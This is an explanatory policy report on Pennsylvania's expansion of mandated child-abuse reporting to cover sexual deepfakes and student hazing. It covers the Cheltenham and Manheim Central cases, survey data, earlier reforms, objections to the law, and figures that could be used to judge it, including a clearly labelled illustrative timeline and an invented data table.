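| 10:40 a.m. | The teacher tells the principal. | The principal decides to investigate before anyone else gets involved. |
| 10:45 a.m. | The principal calls the local police because the picture is still online, and asks what to do about the boy's phone. | The principal assumes that ChildLine has already told the police. |
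| 11:30 a.m. | An officer secures the phone and seeks a warrant to search it. | Staff question the boy first, and he deletes the picture. |
| Noon | The principal calls the girl's parents. | The school waits until it has confirmed every detail. |
| 1:30 p.m. | The police receive ChildLine's copy of the report. | No deadline applies, or the copy goes to the wrong department. |
| 2:00 p.m. | A detective asks the social media company to preserve the account's records. | The police do not contact the company, and its records expire. |
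| 3:00 p.m. | The girl's parents ask the company to remove the picture. | The request leaves out the location of the post, so the 48 hours do not begin. |
| Friday, 9:00 a.m. | The teacher sends ChildLine the written report. | The teacher counts 48 hours as two working days. The safer deadline is 10:20 a.m. on Saturday. |
| Friday, 2:00 p.m. | The school confirms the bullying, notifies both families and prepares its report to the Department of Education. | The school waits for the police to close their case. |
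| Saturday, 3:00 p.m. | The company's time to remove the picture runs out. | Students have posted altered copies elsewhere, which need new requests. |

The lack of a forwarding deadline does almost no harm here because the principal calls the police at 10:45, and they start work before ChildLine's copy arrives. If nobody at the school called them, the police could not start investigating until 1:30 p.m. at the earliest. If the department then waited until Friday to forward the report, the boy would keep his phone for another night.

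The delay is much longer if the teacher tells only the principal, who questions the boy on Thursday afternoon, meets his parents on Friday and calls the police on Monday. The boy then has about four days to delete the picture, and his friends can share it over the weekend. Parents at Council Rock say much the same happened there.

Even in the faster version, the girl may wait a long time for an outcome. In Lancaster, the boys made their admissions in court 21 months after the school reported to ChildLine.

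## Reporting hazing between students

The steps for reporting a deepfake also apply to hazing, which the Senate added to House Bill 2474 in October 2026.

### How hazing entered a bill about AI images

The hazing provisions began with a grand jury in Montgomery County, outside Philadelphia, that spent six months investigating two attacks on a 15-year-old football player at Cheltenham High School. On July 29, 2026, prosecutors announced charges against four coaches and six players, and the grand jury's separate report on the school district came out the same day. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Cheltenham School District faulted by prosecutors in locker-room assaults* (2026), the jurors found that staff had to report hazing between children only if it involved a completed sexual assault, sexual touching or exposure, and not if a sexual assault was only threatened. They recommended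 making hazing itself reportable.

Senator Art Haywood (2026), who represents Cheltenham, took up the recommendation that day. In CBS News' *Pennsylvania lawmaker wants to strengthen mandatory reporting law after Cheltenham hazing arrests*, he predicted a law by the end of the year. The result was Senate Bill 1456, which required mandated reporters to report hazing. Senator Baker, a co-author of the bill, said that adults in schools, athletic programs and youth organizations "may be unsure whether or how to report suspected incidents" (O'Boyle, *Sen. Baker*). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill, and senators later put its provisions into House Bill 2474.

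Both subjects involved the child-on-child exclusion. The grand jury had encountered this rule, which also protected the Lancaster school's staff from charges, and one list of crimes could address both problems. Time was also short, because Pennsylvania's two-year legislative session ended on November 30, 2026, and unfinished bills expire with the session. House Bill 2474 had already passed the House, so after the Senate amended it, it needed only one more House vote.

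On October 9, Lancaster County District Attorney Heather Adams announced a charge in another football case, against a former assistant coach at Manheim Central High School, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Central Pa. football players forced 3 teammates pay a ‘Black tax’* (2026). Adams also urged legislators to make hazing reportable, and they voted to do so 12 days later.

### What counts as hazing

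The current definition of hazing comes from the Timothy J. Piazza Antihazing Law of 2018, named for a Penn State student who died after a fraternity drinking event. Under section 2802 of the criminal code, a person commits hazing by intentionally, knowingly or recklessly making a minor or student do or endure certain things in order to bring them into an organization or to continue or improve their membership or status in it. A school team counts as an organization.

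The statute covers making someone:

- break a federal or state criminal law;
- consume food, drink, drugs or anything else that risks physical or emotional harm;
- endure physical brutality, such as beating, forced exercise or exposure to the cold;
- endure mental brutality, such as sleep deprivation, exclusion from social contact or extreme embarrassment;
- endure sexual brutality;
- endure any other activity that is reasonably likely to cause bodily injury.

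Reasonable and customary athletic training is not hazing, so a coach who orders hard sprints has nothing to report. The victim's consent is not a defense to hazing.

Hazing is a summary offense, or a third-degree misdemeanor if it causes or is reasonably likely to cause bodily injury. Aggravated hazing under section 2803 is a felony. Education Dive's *Pennsylvania becomes 45th state with an anti-hazing law* describes it as hazing that leads to serious injury or death. The statute also requires that the person either acted with reckless indifference to the victim's safety or made the victim take alcohol or drugs.

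Public descriptions of Act 87 refer to "hazing" without separating these grades. If the act adds section 2802 to the listed crimes, even the mildest hazing would be reportable, and so would aggravated hazing, because anyone who commits the aggravated offense also violates section 2802. Oddly, a coach who willfully failed to report basic hazing could then face a two-year sentence, while the students would face at most 90 days in jail, or a year if injury was likely.

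A coach probably does not have to report the hazing of an adult student, such as an 18-year-old senior, to ChildLine, even though it is a crime. Section 2802 covers the hazing of any "minor or student", but the reporting duty applies to listed crimes "against a child".

The law is less clear when the 18-year-old is the one doing the hazing, which is probably common on teams led by seniors. The list appears under the heading "Child-on-child contact", which suggests that it concerns only offenders under 18, but its wording covers the listed crimes "against a child" without mentioning the offender's age. A coach should follow the wording, because it would make little sense to require a report about a 17-year-old captain but not about an 18-year-old one.

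The duty probably extends beyond schools, because the crime of hazing can involve any minor and any club made up mainly of minors. A volunteer with a private youth football club should therefore assume the new duty applies. Troutman Pepper Locke's *New Pennsylvania Hazing Law Requires Immediate Action* (2018), a law firm's summary, describes the 2018 law as applying to secondary schools with grades 7 to 12 and to colleges. That is a fair description of who must adopt anti-hazing policies, but the crime is broader.

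### Cheltenham High School

Prosecutors say teammates attacked the Cheltenham player on August 15 and September 3, 2025. A video of the first attack shows students restraining him while another pokes at his legs and buttocks with a broomstick, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Four Cheltenham High School football coaches, six players charged in assaults* (2026). He told nobody. The second attack came after he took another player's shoulder pads and the whole team had to do extra conditioning as punishment. Witnesses said several players kicked and stomped on him.

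Volunteer coach Ralph Burnley drove the boy home that day. The boy was crying and said teammates had jumped him. According to prosecutors, Burnley then told the other coaches, and head coach Terence Tolbert and associate head coach Darian McFadden called the boy and told him not to tell his mother. Prosecutors also cite a group chat in which coaches wrote that the matter had to be "handled and kept quiet".

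He told his mother four days later, on September 7, and she contacted the school. One employee texted two colleagues that the boy had "a chip on his shoulder" over not making the varsity team. The district called the police only after an anonymous Safe2Say tip on September 18 mentioned a broomstick. It also reported to ChildLine after the tip, according to WHYY's *4 coaches, 6 students charged in Cheltenham High School hazing scandal* (2026).

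The grand jury found "consistent confusion" among staff about which assaults they had to report. It also found that three school investigations had missed the August attack, which became known only when a player testified before the grand jury in January 2026. The jurors wrote that the district had included Tolbert in "every step" of its inquiry. Superintendent Brian Scriven denies that Tolbert helped plan or carry out any investigation. Scriven also says the mother had not reported a sexual assault, and the district properly contacted ChildLine once it learned of a possible reportable offense.

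Prosecutors charged Tolbert, McFadden, Burnley and assistant coach Benjamin Johnson with endangering the welfare of a child and conspiracy. The basic endangerment offense applies to someone who supervises a child and knowingly puts the child at risk by violating a duty of care. It does not depend on the list of reportable crimes. District Attorney Kevin Steele alleges that the coaches learned of the September attack and then encouraged the victim to keep it from his parents.

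All four deny wrongdoing. At a preliminary hearing on September 21, 2026, their lawyers argued that the coaches had acted properly on what they knew and had known nothing about the August attack, according to FOX 29's *Former Cheltenham High School football coaches held on charges*. The victim's testimony may help Burnley. The victim said that Burnley told him he should tell his mother, but that McFadden told him not to, saying, "We'll handle it."

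After a preliminary hearing of nearly eight hours, the judge upheld two endangerment charges and one conspiracy charge against the coaches and dismissed another conspiracy charge, as CBS News' *Case against ex-Cheltenham football coaches charged in hazing investigation* reports. A preliminary hearing only determines whether there is enough evidence for a trial. The two players charged as adults had waived theirs. In late October, the coaches' case was still expected to go to trial.

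### Manheim Central High School

The allegations at Manheim Central date from the spring of 2026. Shore News Network, citing the district attorney, reports that two juveniles demanded that Black teammates pay what they called a "Black tax" to enter the football locker room. When a 16-year-old refused to pay, they allegedly tied him with an extension cord and hit him with elastic exercise bands. He told administrators that assaults happened at least three times a week for about a month. Prosecutors also accuse the two juveniles and an 18-year-old of restraining him in a toilet stall, spraying him with an aerosol and exposing themselves to him.

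In mid-April, two students told Jared Shearer, a teacher and assistant football coach, about the abuse, including indecent exposure. Prosecutors say Shearer did not contact ChildLine. About a month later, a victim's parent contacted the principal, who interviewed a victim and witnesses, reported the abuse to ChildLine and called the police.

Adams charged Shearer with failing to report suspected child abuse. Shearer had already resigned as a coach without giving a reason, according to On3's *Dave Hahn steps down as Manheim Central (Pa.) head football coach*. He is presumed innocent. When Adams announced the charge in October, prosecutors were still investigating whether other mandated reporters had broken the law.

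### Why the charges differ

| | Cheltenham | Manheim Central |
|---|---|---|
| What the coach allegedly heard | Teammates had jumped a player | Teammates had abused players, including by indecent exposure |
| Was it a listed crime then? | No, on the grand jury's reading | Yes, because of the exposure |
| Charges against coaches | Endangerment and conspiracy | Failing to report |
| How long before the police learned of it | At least 15 days | About a month |

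Indecent exposure had been on the list since 2014, so a coach who heard about a single incident had to report it, even if the students responsible were under 18. A month of beatings by other children did not by itself require a report, so the case against Shearer would have been much weaker if the Manheim Central students had described only the beatings and the demands for money.

The players' ages complicate this contrast, because at each school one of the players accused of taking part was already 18 and so outside the child-on-child exclusion. A Cheltenham coach who knew that an 18-year-old had joined in the September attack may therefore have had a duty to report it under the old law. Steele did not charge any coach with failing to report, and the grand jury treated the incident as hazing between children. A volunteer driving a crying boy home may well not have known who was involved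 or how old they were.

Someone who knows about a listed crime and fails to report it does not always commit a crime. Adams also reviewed a Safe2Say tip about Manheim Township High School's lacrosse team. It alleged that on a trip to Ohio in April 2024, a player exposed himself to a teammate while others held the teammate down. Staff never contacted ChildLine, but the district promptly called the police and consulted its lawyer, who recommended a Title IX investigation and did not mention ChildLine. *Former teacher, three students charged in Manheim Central football team hazing* (Lancaster County District Attorney's Office, 2026) announced that the office had found no willful violation. A coach who calls the police but gets poor legal advice is therefore in a much better legal position than one who tells nobody.

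### Would the new duty have changed Cheltenham?

The grand jury thought so, writing that if hazing had been reportable, administrators "would not have had the opportunity" to mishandle the boy's disclosure so badly. That assumes they would have recognized what he disclosed as hazing, which Scriven doubts. He pointed out that the crime depends on the purpose of "initiating, admitting or affiliating" someone, and said staff would not always recognize that purpose immediately.

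Scriven quoted only the first of the two purposes. The second, continuing or enhancing a person's membership or status, fits Cheltenham better because the victim was already on the team. Players said he did not follow the rules at practice, and the September attack came after he had caused the whole team to be punished with extra conditioning. His teammates may have been enforcing their conditions for belonging to the team. Or they may just have been angry about the punishment, in which case the attack was an assault but perhaps not hazing. The charges the Inquirer lists against the players include assault-related offenses and lying to investigators, but not hazing by name.

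A reporter does not have to determine the attackers' motive. If an injured player says that several teammates jumped him in the locker room, a coach has reasonable cause to suspect hazing, even if the police later conclude that it was something else. The coaches had the strongest reason to report because they knew about the shoulder pads and the punishment. An assistant principal who had heard only the mother's account would have had less evidence, though asking the boy why his teammates had attacked him might have provided enough.

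### Hazing, bullying and fights

The following examples assume that Act 87 adds section 2802 to the listed crimes and leaves the rest of section 6304(f) unchanged. All the students are under 18.

In a hypothetical case in February 2027, older members of a wrestling team tell three freshmen that they must drink a bottle of hot sauce and stand outside in their underwear for ten minutes before they can sit with the team. The freshmen laugh and do it, and nobody is hurt. An assistant coach who hears about it must call ChildLine, because the freshmen had to take a risky drink and stand in the cold to be admitted to the group. Their consent and the lack of injury don't remove the duty to report.

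Two eighth-graders trip a classmate in the hallway every morning and mock his stutter. They don't want anything from him, and he isn't hoping to join any group they belong to. This is bullying, which the school must handle under the July 2026 law, but staff don't have to call ChildLine unless the conduct includes another listed crime.

The answer is less certain if all three boys play on the same team. If the two demand that he carry their bags to keep his place, it looks like hazing. If they are trying to make him quit, the statute fits badly because they want to end his membership. The "Black tax" at Manheim Central was a condition for entering the team's locker room, and prosecutors included hazing among the charges against the two juveniles. That suggests the prosecutors read the purpose requirement fairly broadly. A coach who cannot tell which case it is should report it.

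Two soccer players agree to settle an argument in the parking lot after school, and one breaks the other's nose. Under Section 6304(f), a child does not become a perpetrator of child abuse solely by injuring another child in a fight that both entered "by mutual consent". This rule matters most for children who could otherwise be perpetrators, such as teenage stepbrothers who live together, not ordinary teammates. The fight is not hazing either, because it has nothing to do with membership or status, and the coach has no duty to call ChildLine.

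Now suppose the seniors arranged the fight and told both boys that the winner would be accepted as a starter. The boys still agreed to it, but consent does not excuse hazing, and the seniors have probably committed a listed crime. The fight rule only prevents the two boys from being treated as perpetrators of child abuse, so the coach still has a duty to report what the seniors did.

Under section 6304(e), taking part in a contact sport is not in itself reportable, so a hard tackle in a game or practice does not have to be reported merely because it hurts.

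### What coaches and volunteers must do differently

From January 20, 2027, a coach who suspects hazing must contact ChildLine immediately and then notify the person in charge of the school. Telling the head coach satisfies neither requirement. If the events alleged at Cheltenham happened again, Burnley's messages to the other coaches would not count as a report, and saying "we'll handle it" instead of reporting could be a crime. Burnley would have to report even as a volunteer.

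A coach who asks a player to stay silent about hazing risks violating the endangerment statute, which also applies to anyone who, in an official capacity, prevents or interferes with a report of suspected child abuse. Whether that wording covers a report of hazing is open to argument, since hazing may be reportable without being child abuse.

The new duty begins in the middle of the basketball and wrestling seasons. If a player tells a coach in February about hazing that happened in November, the coach should report it, because the suspicion arises after the law takes effect.

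Most coaches should already have a written policy on hazing. According to the law firm Barley Snyder, the 2018 law requires schools to give one to every athletic coach, publish it online, and deal with hazing on or off school property. These policies mainly concern school discipline. Schools will need to rewrite any that tell coaches to take hazing complaints to an athletic director first, because staff who follow them would report in the wrong order.

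Training is the other obvious weakness. Act 126, a state law, requires school employees who have direct contact with children to take at least three hours of training on child abuse every five years. The grand jury found that at least five of Cheltenham's paid football coaches were not up to date. Even a coach who is up to date may have trained in 2025 and not be due again until 2030. School officials at Cheltenham announced a plan to add hazing to annual training, which would close that gap if other districts do the same and check who attends.

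Adams's office also plans to give Lancaster County schools more guidance on reporting. Cheltenham has begun carrying out recommendations from a Center for Safe Schools audit, and in August 2026 it said it was reinforcing its expectations of coaches and planning better locker-room supervision, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The football locker room had an office that coaches rarely used during the 2025 season. A duty to report depends on an adult finding out, and an adult in that office might have heard the attacks.

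## Judging whether the duty to report works

Nobody can yet measure the effects of House Bill 2474 because its new duties have not begun, but there is some indirect evidence. Surveys give a rough idea of how many students sexual deepfakes affect, and Pennsylvania widened its reporting laws once before, after the Sandusky scandal.

### How many students sexual deepfakes affect

Thorn, a nonprofit that works against the sexual exploitation of children, surveyed 1,003 Americans aged 9 to 17 in late 2025, but asked only the 657 teenagers about deepfake nudes. Thorn's *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026) reports that 4 percent of the teenagers said that, to the best of their knowledge, someone had made a deepfake nude of them. Seven percent said they had seen one of another child, 13 percent were not sure, and 2 percent said they had made one.

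The 4 percent who reported being victims are only about 26 of 657 people. With so few, chance may explain why the survey found more victims among boys (5 percent) than girls (2 percent), which does not fit the Pennsylvania school cases, and why the overall share fell from 6 percent in Thorn's *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025). The sample was not random, since Thorn recruited from panels of people who had signed up for surveys and needed a parent's consent for each child. Some victims never learn that a picture of them exists, so a survey cannot count them.

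In Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), 8 percent of the 1,314 teenagers surveyed in the fall of 2025 said they had created AI-generated sexual content, four times the share in Thorn's survey. But Common Sense Media's definition also covers pictures of adults and of people in suggestive clothing, and much of this content would therefore not be reportable.

In a 2024 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights nonprofit, 15 percent of students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone associated with their school, Elizabeth Laird of the center said in Marketplace's *Illicit, sexually explicit deepfakes are becoming a problem in schools* (2024). The figure was 12 percent in the center's 2025 survey, according to Common Sense Media. That survey covered about 1,000 high school students, according to WBHM's *1 in 5 high schoolers has had a romantic AI relationship*.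 The Center for Democracy and Technology (2024) also reports a much larger figure, 40 percent of 1,316 students, but that figure includes nonsexual deepfakes.

The share of students who have heard about a deepfake helps show how often a teacher might hear of one too. It doesn't measure the share who are victims, because a whole school can hear about one picture.

Pennsylvania had about 2.7 million children in the mid-2010s, of whom perhaps 750,000 were aged 13 to 17. If Thorn's figure of 4 percent applied to them, about 30,000 teenagers would have been victims at some point. If mandated reporters learned of a tenth of those cases in one year and reported each separately, ChildLine would receive roughly 3,000 more reports, or about 8 percent more than in 2025.

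### Counts of AI-related reports

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, which collects reports of online child sexual exploitation from technology companies and the public. It received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. An early version of NCMEC's page *Generative AI (GAI)* gave a total of 1.5 million for 2025. Amazon's AI services submitted 1.1 million of those reports, none of which contained information anyone could act on. A later version of the page gave the 2025 total as "more than 400,000".

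Including one company's reports thus made the total almost four times as large, without any change in the number of children harmed. The lower total still includes more than 200,000 reports with too little information to show how anyone had used AI. Just over 7,000 reports concerned users who had generated or possessed AI-made CSAM.

NCMEC also says that more than 275 "direct victims" of such material were identified in 2024 and 2025 combined. The true number of victims is certainly higher, because NCMEC can count a child only after someone has identified them. One case can also involve many children, as the Lancaster case did.

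The count of AI-generated files depends on who labels them. Between January 2023 and December 2025, NCMEC's staff labeled more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies that submitted the reports labeled about 11,000. According to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, mainstream platforms report the CSAM they find but do not systematically check whether AI made it. These platforms may also never see pictures that students pass from phone to phone.

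### How schools respond

*Addressing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) summarizes a Stanford study of how schools and others handle these images. The researchers interviewed 52 people between June 2024 and February 2025 and obtained documents about incidents at five schools in California, New Jersey, Texas and Washington. They could not arrange interviews with any school leaders, and only one teacher took part, so the study includes little of the schools' own perspective.

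Interviewees disagreed about how common the incidents were. Pfefferkorn concluded that the number did not seem overwhelmingly high, but noted that schools may handle cases internally, which would hide them. Most schools were not teaching students about "nudify" apps, which make fake nudes, and teachers generally had no training in how to deal with them.

Pfefferkorn suggests that some schools may not have reported incidents promptly because reporting laws were unclear, staff did not know the law, or schools wanted to hide the problem. House Bill 2474 clarifies the law, as Pfefferkorn had recommended states do. Staff who did not know the old rules will need training to learn the new ones. A principal who wants to avoid a scandal may take the risk of prosecution more seriously now that the duty is clear, but prosecutors can act only if they learn that an incident went unreported.

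### What happened after the Sandusky reforms

Pennsylvania enacted 24 child protection laws in 2014 and 2015, and most took effect by the end of 2014. According to the Pennsylvania Department of Human Services' *Annual Child Protective Services Report 2015*, the laws widened the definitions of child abuse and perpetrator, clarified the reporting process and increased the penalties for failing to report. The state also paid for or arranged training on recognizing and reporting abuse, which 497,285 people took in 2015.

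The first two columns of figures below come from the Pennsylvania Department of Human Services' *2016 Annual Child Protective Services Report*. The figures for unanswered calls come from a state audit of ChildLine, with the 2014 figure calculated by subtraction.

| Year | Reports of suspected abuse | Share substantiated | Unanswered ChildLine calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 29,517 | About 10.6% | About 7,000 |
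| 2015 | 42,018 | 10.2% | About 42,000 (22%) |
| 2016 | 44,359 | 10.4% | More than 9,000 in the first half (11%) |

#### More reports and more confirmed abuse

Reports rose by 42 percent in one year, and the share that investigators substantiated barely changed, so the number of substantiated reports rose by more than a third, to 4,305. If nervous teachers and doctors had been calling mainly about trivial matters, the share should have fallen much further. The Associated Press' *State data* gave a somewhat larger fall at the time, from 11.4 to 10.4 percent. The department later changed how it assigns reports to years, which explains at least part of the difference.

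These figures do not prove that the reforms helped adults find more abused children. Under the wider definition, investigators could substantiate acts that had not counted as abuse in 2014. The department warned that it could not accurately compare reports under the old and new laws. Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026), a commentary on the national figures, argues that later declines in reports also depend too much on changes in state policy and practice to show what is happening to children.

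Counts of deaths and near-deaths are also an imperfect test of the duty to report, although such cases are harder to overlook. Pennsylvania recorded between 80 and 92 a year from 2009 to 2014 and 127 in 2016, according to NBC Philadelphia, but the state attributed that rise partly to the new definition too. The total for 2025 was 140.

The reforms did have a benefit that is hard to measure. Deborah Harrison, who runs a children's advocacy center in York County, told abc27 News that people now understand they have a legal obligation to report and do not have to be certain. She said, "Well, you're not an investigator," in response to people who were afraid of making a false report.

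#### A hotline that could not keep up

ChildLine was not ready for the extra calls. Auditors found that it was never adequately staffed in 2015, according to the Pennsylvania Auditor General's *Auditor General DePasquale Says Audit Leads to Major Changes at ChildLine* (2016). In May 2016, the state's human services secretary, Ted Dallas, said that new staff had cut the share of unanswered calls to 12 percent and that he expected it to reach 4 percent within weeks, according to the Associated Press (2016). The auditors found that the share was 11 percent for the first half of 2016.

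The department was also sometimes slow to forward reports from calls that did get through. It aimed to send reports to county agencies and police within two hours, but auditors found that 22 of the 85 referrals they reviewed took longer, and a couple took more than a day. Unless Act 87 sets a deadline for forwarding image reports, this internal goal may be the closest thing to one, if it still exists.

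ChildLine and the counties seem to be managing better now. Reports fell to 39,486 in 2025, fewer than in 2015. According to the Pennsylvania Department of Human Services, abuse investigations that took longer than 60 days rose from 254 in 2021 to 661 in 2023, mostly because counties were short of staff, then fell to 72 in 2025. Governor Shapiro's 2026–27 budget included $658,000 for ChildLine staffing and for training. The department did not mention unanswered calls, the main problem last time, when it announced these figures.

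### Studies of broader and narrower laws

Western Australia offers a closer parallel to Pennsylvania's new duty. In January 2009 it began requiring teachers, doctors, nurses, midwives and police to report suspected child sexual abuse. *Impact of a new mandatory reporting law on reporting and identification of child sexual abuse* (Mathews, Lee and Norman, 2016) compared these professions' reports in the three years before the law with those in the four years after it. On average, reports rose from 662 to 2,448 a year, and substantiated investigations rose from 160 to 327.

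The share of reports that led to a substantiated finding fell from about 24 to 13 percent, yet authorities identified twice as many abused children. The share of reports they investigated fell for two years and then recovered, which suggests that the system needed time to adjust. The study had no comparison state, so publicity or other changes might explain some of the increase.

*Universal Mandatory Reporting Policies and the Odds of Identifying Child Physical Abuse* (Ho, Gross and Bettencourt, 2017) found less benefit. It used federal data for 2013 to compare states where every adult must report suspected abuse with states, including Pennsylvania, where only certain groups must. Rates of confirmed physical abuse reports did not differ, and an individual report was less likely to be confirmed where every adult had to report. Because the study compared states in a single year, it cannot separate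 the effect of the law from other differences between them. It also concerns who must report, which House Bill 2474 does not change; the bill changes what they must report.

### Objections to the new duty

#### It could overload ChildLine

The surge after 2014 is the best evidence for this objection, and in some places it lasted more than a year. In Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, reports rose from 11.68 per 1,000 children in 2015 to 13.43 in 2016, according to KDKA.

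House Bill 2474 is much narrower than the earlier reforms, which changed the definition of abuse and added to the list of mandated reporters. ChildLine could probably absorb 3,000 extra reports in a year more easily than the 12,500 it gained in 2015. But hazing will add more calls, and if the duty covers pictures that teenagers take and share willingly, as a literal reading suggests, reports about those pictures could outnumber reports about deepfakes. In Thorn's survey, 9 percent of all minors said they had shared a nude picture or video of themselves, more than twice the share of teenagers who knew of a deepfake nude of themselves. A legislator worried about overload could do more by excluding willingly shared pictures than by weakening the duty for deepfakes.

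#### It could draw more children into the justice system

Pfefferkorn writes that criminal charges against children who make deepfake nudes appear to be rare in the United States. House Bill 2474 sends every image report to police, so charges will probably become more common in Pennsylvania. Pfefferkorn is deeply skeptical of treating these children as criminals, partly because the United States already locks up young people at higher rates than other countries do, and recommends that states consider counseling and education first. Some people interviewed for the Stanford study favored prosecution.

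WHYY reported that state Attorney General Dave Sunday argued at the West Chester roundtable that the Lancaster case would deter other students by showing them "real-life, real-world consequences". There is little evidence either way. One study that Pfefferkorn cites found that most minors already know it is illegal to make deepfake nudes of other children, so ignorance of the law is probably not the main reason some of them do it.

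A report does not have to lead to a charge or a formal court case. Schools are also poorly placed to decide which students deserve leniency, since they may want to protect a popular boy or their own reputation. The better reply to this objection is therefore to keep the duty to report and limit what happens afterward. A few states have done this by requiring counseling or education for young or first-time offenders who make AI-generated CSAM. The April version of House Bill 2474 has no such rule.

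#### Students could stop confiding in adults

Few students confide in school staff as it is. When Common Sense Media asked teenagers whom they would be comfortable talking to about disturbing AI-generated content, 48 percent named close friends, 42 percent a parent or guardian, and only 13 percent a school counselor or teacher. Nineteen percent said they would not be comfortable talking to anyone.

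Thorn asked minors who had told nobody about a sexual interaction online why they hadn't. Forty-five percent said they were embarrassed and worried about being judged, and 32 percent feared trouble with their family. Thirteen percent worried that police would get involved, and 7 percent feared trouble at school. Shame seems to stop many more children from telling someone than fear of the police does, though fewer than 100 people answered and the question was not about deepfakes.

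The objection still stands, because these children answered before Pennsylvania required such reports. Students may fear the police more once they know that a counselor must report. That fear is most likely to silence a girl who has sent a nude picture herself. The victim of a deepfake, who has done nothing wrong, may be more willing to speak knowing that the adult will act. Much will depend on how staff explain the duty. A counselor who explains it before students disclose anything at least avoids promising secrecy and then having to break that promise.

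Friends may matter more than victims as a source of reports. At Council Rock, according to parents, boys at the school told the principal about the images. Anonymity, which Safe2Say already offers, would help such students. In Thorn's survey, 79 percent of minors said it would make them more likely to report someone to an online platform.

#### It works only after the harm

Reporting an image cannot undo its creation. In the Stanford study, some schools were slow to act on tips or paid more attention to punishment than to victims. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *In Deep Trouble* (2024) found that, according to students and teachers, schools offer victims few resources such as counseling or help removing images. House Bill 2474 does not address these problems.

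An early report can still prevent later harm. In Lancaster, the boys kept trading images after the school received the first tip. But preventing the first image requires other measures, such as restricting nudify apps or teaching students about them. Pfefferkorn points out, however, that a lesson about the apps might prompt some students to try them.

### Approaches in California and Texas

In California, a mandated reporter can report to the police, the sheriff or the county welfare department. The reporter must telephone as soon as practically possible and send a written report within 36 hours, and the agencies must pass reports on to each other. A teacher there who learns of a reportable deepfake can therefore make the first call to the police.

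California's approach removes one possible delay, but a central hotline such as ChildLine has staff who take these calls all day, and it lets the state count the reports in one place. Pennsylvania could get most of the benefits of both by requiring a call to ChildLine and, when images might spread or disappear, a second call to the local police.

Texas legislators considered a bill that focused on schools instead. According to Pfefferkorn, it would have added deepfake nudes to the state's definition of cyberbullying, required school districts to cover them in their policies, and let public schools discipline students for releasing or threatening to release them. Principals would have had clear authority to act even when police did not. But a school policy alone still lets the school decide whether to involve outsiders, and that decision is what went wrong in the Lancaster case. With its July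 2026 cyberbullying law, Pennsylvania now has elements of both approaches.

### Figures that would show whether the law works

The Child Protective Services Law requires the department to send the governor and legislature an annual report on child abuse, but that report may not help much in judging the new duty. An image report might not count as a report of "suspected child abuse", so the department could leave it out of the main total. If the department does include image reports, the share substantiated will fall even if the law works, because a county agency usually cannot substantiate abuse by a classmate. Adding 4,000 such reports to the 2025 figures would lower the share from 11.6 to about 10.5 percent.

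A legislator or journalist could ask for these figures instead, as totals that identify no child:

- the hours from when any staff member first heard about an image to the report to ChildLine, with the number of cases that took more than 24;
- the hours from that report to its arrival at the police department, with the share that took two or less;
- the hours until police secured a phone or asked a company to preserve records;
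- the number of unanswered ChildLine calls;
- the number of reports about pictures that teenagers took of themselves and shared willingly;
- how many of the children reported faced no action, an informal settlement or juvenile court;
- the number of cases in which staff knew about an image but police learned of it from someone else.

Any measure of reporting delay has to start when a staff member first hears about an image. Otherwise it would leave out the time a school spent on a long internal inquiry. Schools would therefore need to record when a student or parent first told them.

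The following table shows how these figures might look for sexual deepfakes made by minors. All the numbers are invented.

| Invented figures | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from school staff to ChildLine | 60 | 240 |
| Reports with an identifiable victim | 54 | 144 |
| Median hours from first adult knowledge to report | 40 | 3 |
| Median hours from report to police | 2 | 5 |
| Cases in which police had records preserved within 48 hours of first adult knowledge | 18 | 96 |
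| Cases in which staff knew but police learned from someone else | 24 | 12 |

In this example reports quadruple, which could mean more deepfakes, more reporting or both. School staff act much faster, but ChildLine slows down, and at least half of its reports take five hours or more to reach police. A legislator who saw this could ask for more ChildLine staff or a legal deadline without concluding that the duty itself had failed.

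The share of cases in which police had records preserved depends on which cases are counted. Among all reported cases, it rose from 30 percent in 2026 to 40 percent in 2027. But many of the additional reports in 2027 are rumors with no identifiable victim, and police may have no account to ask about. If every preserved record belongs to a case with an identifiable victim, the share among those cases doubled from 33 to 67 percent.

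The last row comes closest to what the sponsors wanted to change. In 2026, staff knew about 84 cases and failed to report 24 of them, or 29 percent. In 2027, they failed to report 12 of 252, or about 5 percent. Both figures leave out cases that never reached anyone outside the school, so an anonymous survey of Pennsylvania students every year or two would be a useful check.

Anyone who wants a fair comparison should ask for the 2026 figures soon, because some records from early 2026 could be deleted within months of the new duty taking effect. Under the rules the department described in its 2016 report, ChildLine keeps an unfounded report for one year and must then delete it within 120 days, unless the family receives services.
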